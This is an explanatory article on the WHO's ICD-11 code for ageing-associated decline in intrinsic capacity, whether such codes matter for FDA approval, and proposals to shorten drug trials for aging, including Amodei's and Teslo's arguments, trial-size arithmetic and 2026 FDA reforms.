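The WHO kept "old age" as an index term because doctors still write it and coders need to know where it belongs. The January 2026 release, according to Find-A-Code's *MG2A Ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity*, marks the phrase as deprecated, meaning its use is discouraged, but still lists "ageing", "senescence", "senility" and "old age exhaustion" under MG2A. A death certificate that gives only "old age" is therefore counted in the same category as before, under a more technical name. Campaigners got rid of the label they found offensive, but the statistics will improve only if the new name discourages doctors from writing vague certificates. The index also lists "frailty" under MG2A, although Rabheru and colleagues insist that frailty and low intrinsic capacity are different.

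### How longevity advocates responded

In January 2022, two groups of advocates defended the original code in letters to the same journal, both with the same title. In *Advanced pathological ageing should be represented in the ICD*, Bischof, Maier and colleagues (2022) argued that the code was about biological aging, which medicine might treat, and was never meant to turn a person's age in years into an illness. Their coauthors included Sinclair and Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs the AI drug company Insilico Medicine. Sinclair also complained on Twitter about the new wording.

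The second letter came from Ilia Stambler, Daria Khaltourina and two other advocates. Fight Aging!'s *Further Wrangling Over the Definition of Aging as a Disease* reproduces much of it. They pointed out that the category had existed in ICD-10 and argued that it was the opposite of ageist, because it drew attention to health problems that doctors might otherwise dismiss as normal in old age. Banerjee and colleagues also feared that doctors would neglect older patients' health problems, but thought the code would cause this. Neither side had data on how doctors treat patients after using such a code.

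Both letters were written when it seemed the WHO might delete the category altogether. After seeing the actual change, Stambler wrote in Longevity for All's *Advanced pathological ageing should be represented in the ICD* (2022) that it was "even better" for longevity research. He argued that "old age" had been ambiguous, whereas researchers could define, measure and try to improve a decline in intrinsic capacity. He also noted that neither version called aging a disease and that the field still needed good tests. His allies at the International Longevity Alliance were less careful, and their *Aging is a medical target in ICD-11 with 2 codes* announced that treatments could now directly target aging under the classification.

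*Why aging shouldn't be classified as a disease*, a 2025 article in The Conversation, instead called the change a blow to scientists who had fought for disease status. It did set back their cause, but Stambler's view has proved a better guide to what researchers would find useful. According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation, early results of Justice's survey suggested that many of XPRIZE's advisers, judges and contestants favored approaches based on function rather than disease, with intrinsic capacity as one possible framework.

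### Whether the code affects drug approval

Many people on both sides believed that an ICD code makes drug approval possible. Fight Aging! wrote that regulators and insurers use the ICD to decide "just about everything" about which treatments are permitted. Schuler, who was not campaigning for aging drugs, wrote that all new drugs need ICD codes for registration. The WHO encourages this belief a little by describing ICD-11 as a classification that "informs regulation".

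The claim is wrong about the FDA. Federal rules require a drug's label to name a "recognized disease or condition", or a symptom or other manifestation of one, but they do not say that recognition depends on the ICD. The FDA's *Indications and Usage Section of Labeling* (2018), still a draft guide for companies, says the agency "does not endorse any particular resource" for the names of diseases, conditions or symptoms. The terms must be scientifically valid and familiar to health professionals. A company could cite MG2A as evidence that doctors recognize a decline in intrinsic capacity, which might help a little, but it could make the same case with medical guidelines and published research.

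After the FDA approves a drug, it does use standard codes so that computers can search the label. These codes come from SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary separate from the ICD, according to the FDA's *Medical Condition*. The FDA's older *CDER Data Standards Manual* listed the American version of ICD-9 as the main source of terms for indexing drug indications, which may be one origin of the belief that the ICD matters for approval. But an index only records what the agency has decided, and is not evidence that a drug works.

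A broad name would also achieve little under the draft guide. When a drug affects only some aspects of a condition, or when a field has no standard endpoints, the FDA wants the label to state the specific benefit. An insomnia drug's label, for example, should state whether the drug helps people fall asleep, stay asleep or both. If a trial succeeds on a composite endpoint, the label should list the components. So even if the FDA accepted "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity" as a condition, a company whose drug improved walking would probably get a label for improved walking.

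Senility had a code for decades, but the FDA never approved a drug for it. MG2A has been in official use since January 2022, and it has not led to an approval either.

### Billing and research money

ICD codes matter more for payment, but American doctors do not bill with ICD-11. They use ICD-10-CM, a US adaptation of the previous revision. *ICD-11 Key Facts* (2023), from NCVHS, the committee that advises the US health department on health statistics, notes that doctors bear the work of documenting the codes for reimbursement. ICD-10-CM already has a code close to MG2A, which is R54, "age-related physical debility". The code records why a patient needed care, but it does not oblige an insurer to pay for a drug. Medicare's drug benefit, for instance, generally covers a drug only for uses that the FDA has approved or that certain reference works support, so coverage of most new drugs depends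 on approval.

Gingery (2022) reported in *ICD Code Breaking* that rare diseases often lack their own codes and that this could be adding to patients' costs. An aging drug might face the same problem, but only once it was on the market.

The United States is unlikely to adopt ICD-11 soon. NCVHS (2024) was still urging the health department to begin work on adoption, and RACmonitor's *ICD-11 in 2025* (2025) described the country as in an exploratory phase. Adopting it for death statistics is a separate decision. Skurka and Watzlaf (2021) told NCVHS that reporting causes of death was a condition of US membership in the WHO, but the government declared its withdrawal complete in January 2026. The WHO also sets no penalty for staying with ICD-10.

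Research funders do not seem to have waited for the code either. The United States does not use MG2A, yet ARPA-H is paying for PROSPR, and the National Institute on Aging has long paid for research on the biology of aging. Stambler and colleagues argued that research on aging drugs needs suitable ICD codes. Such codes would help researchers find patients in medical records and compare results between countries, but a trial can recruit people by their walking speed or memory without one.

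The code's clearest influence so far has been on vocabulary. The Reagan-Udall Foundation announced the May 2026 meeting as a discussion of intrinsic capacity "as defined by the WHO ICD-11 framework", and the editorial *Aligning gerotherapeutic endpoints with intrinsic capacity* (2026) linked MG2A to endpoints for aging drugs. At the meeting, Beard cited the code as a sign that intrinsic capacity was already in successful use. The WHO had promoted the idea before it renamed the code, so the code may reflect the idea's acceptance more than it caused it. According to the foundation's summary, Beard also acknowledged that the field still lacked practical measures sensitive enough for the trials that regulators rely on.

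## Proposals to shorten drug trials

A new code or label would not speed up trials, and slow trials delay every kind of drug. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI will make this delay matter much more. In October 2024, he predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He guessed that the human lifespan could double to about 150 years, which he considered on trend because life expectancy had nearly doubled in the 20th century. The comparison is weak because, as Amodei acknowledges, the earlier gain came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood. He thought the most important missing tool might be reliable biomarkers of aging, which a drug could improve only if it also slowed aging.

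In the same essay, Amodei blamed much of the slowness of trials, "though by no means all", on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. COVID vaccines worked very well and won approval in nine months, though he thinks two months would have been enough.

Dario Amodei was more worried about regulators in a 2026 interview than he had been earlier. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the interview as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei said AI would find drugs so quickly that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up". But he also said that regulators in rich countries find it hard to stop a product that is clearly the best available and worth a lot of money. He was a little worried that the benefits would arrive too slowly in those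 countries, and more worried that people in poor countries would miss out. His position is milder than the claim that regulation will decide how long people live.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European process. He argued that regulators should decide now what proof they would need to accept AI methods in place of slow experiments. The methods he proposed include models of how the body absorbs and responds to a drug, predictions of toxicity that could replace some animal tests, and better choice of doses. He also suggested synthetic control arms, in which researchers compare treated patients with data on similar untreated people instead of recruiting a full placebo group, and wanted AI to help develop surrogate endpoints, especially for aging and brain diseases.

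In the same essay, Amodei calls for stricter rules for AI itself, including mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and letting the government block their release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He argues that AI brings dangers nobody has handled before, while drug regulators may be too sceptical of medicines that AI has made safer and more predictable.

Most of the items on his list would shorten the early stages of development. Synthetic controls could shrink the large final trials, but they can give misleading results, especially when a drug's effect is modest. The 2014 British study that made metformin look promising also compared patients with people selected from medical records, and later research did not support its result.

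### How a drug's strength changes the size of a trial

A standard formula shows how much a stronger drug helps. Suppose that half the participants get the drug, half get a placebo, and the trial counts an event such as a heart attack or death. The number of events it needs is:

events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln HR)²

HR, the hazard ratio, is the event rate on the drug divided by the rate on placebo, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 1.96 holds the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. (The estimates for TAME above used 80%, so they are lower.) If 3% of the placebo group have an event each year, the results are roughly:

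| Reduction in events | HR | Events needed | Person-years | People in a five-year trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 3,780 | 133,000 | 27,000 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 844 | 31,000 | 6,300 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 88 | 3,900 | 780 |

If a drug reduces the event rate by 20%, the two groups average 2.7 events per 100 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year), so observing 844 events takes about 31,000 person-years. Testing a drug that halves the rate takes only an eighth as much follow-up, so Amodei is right about drugs that have strong effects soon after treatment starts.

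A delayed benefit can cancel this advantage. If a drug halved the death rate, but only after three years of treatment, it would look about as effective in a five-year trial as a drug that cut deaths by 20% from the start. The trial would then need around 840 deaths to detect the benefit, instead of 88. If the benefit began after ten years, a five-year trial would find nothing, however many people joined. A drug that slows the build-up of damage in healthy 45-year-olds might well have this kind of delay.

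Younger people also die less often. If 0.3% of the placebo group died each year instead of 3%, a trial of a drug that halved deaths would need about 39,000 person-years of follow-up. That is more than a trial in the older group would need for a drug that cut deaths by 20%.

A strong benefit also does not make rare harms easier to find. In the 780-person trial, 390 people would take the drug. If none of them had a particular side effect, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 130. Doctors might accept that risk in a cancer drug, but it would be alarming in a pill for millions of healthy people.

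### Osteoporosis and the cost of proof

Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make clinical trials faster and cheaper, replied to the Patel interview in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). She argues that Amodei conflates a trial's chance of success with its speed. Only about 10% of drugs that enter human trials win approval, and AI may well raise that share, but clinics would still have to recruit patients and follow them long enough to observe outcomes.

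Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, the loss of bone strength that mostly affects women after menopause. Removing a rat's ovaries causes similar bone loss, and a drug's effect in these rats predicts its effect in women unusually well. Osteoporosis drugs succeed in 83.7% of Phase 3 trials, against about 57.8% for all diseases. Yet she counts only two such drugs left in late-stage development, which suggests that better candidates aren't enough to attract companies. A Phase 3 trial has to count fractures, which are fairly rare, so it typically enrolls 10,000 to 16,000 people, lasts three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

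The pipeline may be even thinner. *Proxy Praxis*, a case study from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, names the two most advanced candidates and lists one of them as only in Phase 2.

Osteoporosis is a good test of whether reliable drugs attract investment, but a weaker test of Amodei's claim, because a drug that is very likely to work may still have only a moderate effect. But even drugs with large effects have needed large trials. Romosozumab, which the FDA approved in 2019, cut new spinal fractures by 73% in one year in a trial of about 7,200 women. By the formula, about 25 fractures would have been enough to detect that effect. The company also needed to measure the drug's smaller effect on other fractures and to look for rare harms. The drug now carries a warning about heart risks.

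Cancer research gives Teslo's argument some broader support. She cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers with solid tumors. About 92% of blood cancer approvals rest on quick surrogate endpoints, compared with about half of solid tumor approvals, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The study estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. Aging drugs would face the longest delays, since the most convincing endpoints for aging take the longest to observe.

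Doctors have measured bone mineral density since the 1980s, and nearly every osteoporosis trial has recorded it. In 2013 a group of academics set out to show that it could serve as a surrogate for fractures. According to IFP, they had to track down data on more than 150,000 participants in 50 randomized trials, often from companies that had since merged or sold the drug. This took until 2018, and the FDA's review took another seven years. The project cost about $2 million, less than 1% of the cost of one fracture trial. But each company would benefit from the surrogate whether or not it had helped pay for the work, so none had much reason to pay.

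On 19 December 2025 the FDA (2025) accepted the change in total hip bone density after 24 months as a validated surrogate for Phase 3 trials in postmenopausal women at risk of fracture. IFP had estimated that such trials could need 500 to 1,000 people, cost less than $100 million and take under 18 months. That duration now looks too short, because the approved measure alone takes two years.

The FDA had reason to be cautious. In a 1990s trial, fluoride made bones denser but didn't prevent fractures, because it also made them brittle. Smaller trials can also miss dangers. Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib met its goals for effectiveness, but Merck dropped it after a program with more than 16,000 women showed a higher risk of stroke, which a trial of 1,000 women would probably have missed.

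The comparison is discouraging for aging. AI could have helped to sort and analyze the bone data, but much of the delay came from negotiating access to it. Bone researchers also had dozens of trials of drugs that worked. FDA staff say this evidence is missing for a surrogate of aging, and AI cannot produce it without the trials.

### Whether AI could replace human testing

A reader commenting on Teslo's Asimov Press article argues that she has the wrong kind of AI in mind. According to the commenter, an AI as capable as the best researchers could invent better ways of testing drugs, such as accurate simulations or organs grown from a patient's own cells. If these gave answers 100 times faster than trials and almost always matched what happened in people, a short trial could confirm the result. The commenter adds that nobody would demand 15 years of follow-up if every patient with a chronic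 disease became healthy within months.

This is the best reply to Teslo, because she reasons mainly from AI systems that learn from existing data. It works better for treatments that reverse decline than for those that prevent it. If a therapy restored strength and memory to frail 80-year-olds, a trial could show it within a year, whatever the mechanism. A pill that kept healthy 50-year-olds from declining would produce no such visible change. A simulation could predict that they would live longer, but researchers would have to check such predictions against actual human lifespans before relying on them, and the first checks would be slow. Teslo similarly argues that models used in drug design need human data, which come from trials.

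Insilico Medicine, Zhavoronkov's company, used AI to choose the target for its drug rentosertib and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of older people in which scar tissue gradually fills the lungs. In a Phase 2a trial with 71 patients in China, those on the highest dose could forcefully breathe out an average of 98 ml more air after 12 weeks, while the placebo group could breathe out 20 ml less. The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 people.

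Insilico also applied aging clocks to data from the trial to see whether the drug affected biological age as well as the lungs. This is an inexpensive way to learn something about aging from an ordinary disease trial. However, all the participants had lung fibrosis, which involves inflammation and scarring. These also change with age, so a clock that picks them up will show a sick person as older. If treatment eases the disease, the same clock may show the patient getting younger even if the rest of the body is aging as fast as before.

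To test whether the drug slows aging or only treats fibrosis, researchers could give it to older people without fibrosis, or check whether patients' other organs improved more than better breathing would explain. Even then, a 12-week trial is far too short to show that a change in an aging clock predicts better health, which the FDA requires.

### Notification instead of permission

Teslo proposes running many more small, early trials. In the United States, both the FDA and an ethics board review a Phase 1 trial before it starts. In Australia, most early trials need approval only from an ethics committee, which also considers the science. The company then notifies the national regulator, which can inspect or stop the trial but does not review it first. Teslo says Australian sites can start dosing about twice as fast, an estimate based on informal interviews with industry leaders.

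The main benefit for aging research would be that researchers could test more compounds in people and drop the failures sooner. The approval date of any one drug would change little, because a company that saved six months before Phase 1 would still face the same Phase 3 trial. Teslo would let the FDA keep its power to intervene in riskier trials, such as those of novel gene therapies. These would probably include trials of treatments like Life Biosciences' ER-100, which are among the most ambitious in the field.

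In June 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a more cautious version, a pilot in which approved research institutions would help companies prepare and review their first trials in people. The pilot aims to shorten the time from identifying a drug to first testing it in humans, according to the FDA's *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026). *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* (Wicks, 2026) explains that the agency would mainly change what happens before its 30-day review begins. Companies would still need that review, the step that Australia leaves out.

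The National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical products, opposed the pilot as proposed in its comment *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026), but accepted that partnerships like those in the pilot could improve applications. The FDA launched the program on 15 September (Wu, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, 2026). Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) had cautioned in June that the time savings were still a policy goal and that nobody had demonstrated them.

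### Selling a drug before the proof is complete

Conditional approval would go further by letting a company sell a drug while it gathers the final evidence. The THRIVE Act would do this for drugs that extend healthspan. US law already allows it for some animal drugs, if the company shows that the drug is safe and properly made, and that there is a "reasonable expectation" that it works. The company can then sell the drug for up to five years, renewing the approval each year, while it finishes proving that the drug works.

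The company Loyal is taking this route with LOY-002, a daily pill meant to lengthen the lives of dogs that are at least 10 years old and weigh at least 14 pounds. Loyal announced in February 2025 that the FDA's veterinary center had accepted that the drug had a reasonable expectation of effectiveness, and later that the center had accepted its safety data. The agency is therefore willing to consider longer life a benefit in itself, at least in dogs, without first requiring a validated biomarker of aging.

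LOY-002 has not yet been proven to make dogs live longer. Loyal is testing this in a placebo-controlled trial of about 1,300 pet dogs. By the formula above, about two-thirds of them would have to die for the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting a 20% cut in the death rate. The dogs were old when they joined, so that could happen within several years, and the five-year limit is therefore reasonable.

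A five-year conditional approval would leave little time to show that a drug extends human life. In a trial of 3,000 people aged about 70, of whom around 2% die each year, fewer than 300 would die in five years. The trial could reliably detect a benefit only if the drug cut deaths by about a third. A conditional approval for people would therefore have to rely on evidence about illness or loss of function, or last much longer, as it would under the THRIVE Act's two five-year periods.

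Under accelerated approval, a drug that fails can also be hard to remove from the market. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the agency did not withdraw approval until 2023. If approval expired by itself, as conditional approval does for animal drugs, the company would have to justify keeping the drug on the market. Also, few people will accept a chance of getting a placebo once they can buy the drug. Loyal avoided this problem by starting its trial before it had anything to sell, and a law for human drugs could require companies to do the same.

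### What the FDA has changed

Under the FDA's most prominent reform, the agency would normally ask for one main trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of two trials. The confirmatory evidence could come from animal studies, related drugs or patient records, among other sources. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its center for vaccines and other biologics, announced the change in February 2026 in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*.

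The change was smaller than it sounded, because Congress had allowed approval on this basis since 1997. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017, new drugs were already most often approved on one study. A firm promise not to require a second trial would still be valuable when a prevention trial costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It would save more money than time, because companies often run their two trials simultaneously.

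Approving a drug on one trial instead of two increases the risk of approving one that doesn't work. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in a single trial, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing beneficial in both of two trials. Other evidence has to compensate for the missing second trial, and for an aging drug, much of that evidence would come from mice and unvalidated biomarkers.

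Under Makary, the agency also moved toward receiving trial data in real time and planned a 2026 pilot of AI in early trials. Real-time data could remove the months of waiting between phases and might reveal a safety problem sooner, but the participants in a prevention trial would still fall ill at the same rate.

The way Makary made policy put some of his reforms at risk. He often announced them in journals and at press events. In *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former senior FDA officials said they were concerned about how the agency had developed the one-trial policy. The Associated Press’s *FDA's new playbook* (2026) described many announcements but little rulemaking. AgencyIQ's *Policy and promises*, a review of his first year, found that some policies had taken effect while others existed only in press releases.

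Makary resigned in May 2026. In July his temporary successor, the lawyer Kyle Diamantas, disowned some of the policies that had appeared only in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. The disowned policies included those on trials of CAR-T, a therapy that uses a patient's own engineered immune cells, and on approving individualized treatments because their mechanism is plausible.

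The one-trial approach has lasted better. According to RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*, the agency put it into draft guidance in June, after Makary had left. The early-trial pilot with research institutions also went ahead under Diamantas. Both are part of Operation TrialBlazer. Pharmaceutical Executive reports that the program also includes draft guidance on using computer models to choose the first dose given to people. That is close to an item on Amodei's list. Draft guidance does not bind the agency, though, and a later commissioner could leave it unfinished.

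The FDA will probably have several more commissioners soon. Diamantas's resignation took effect on 4 December 2026 (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Sara Brenner, a physician and former deputy head of the agency, is now acting commissioner. She helped run a program that sped up reviews of drugs the administration favored, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026). Acting heads can typically serve about seven months. President Trump withdrew his latest nominee for permanent commissioner in November, and Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so the agency may have a series of temporary leaders until 2029. A company that started a six-year prevention trial today would have to expect different people to judge the results.
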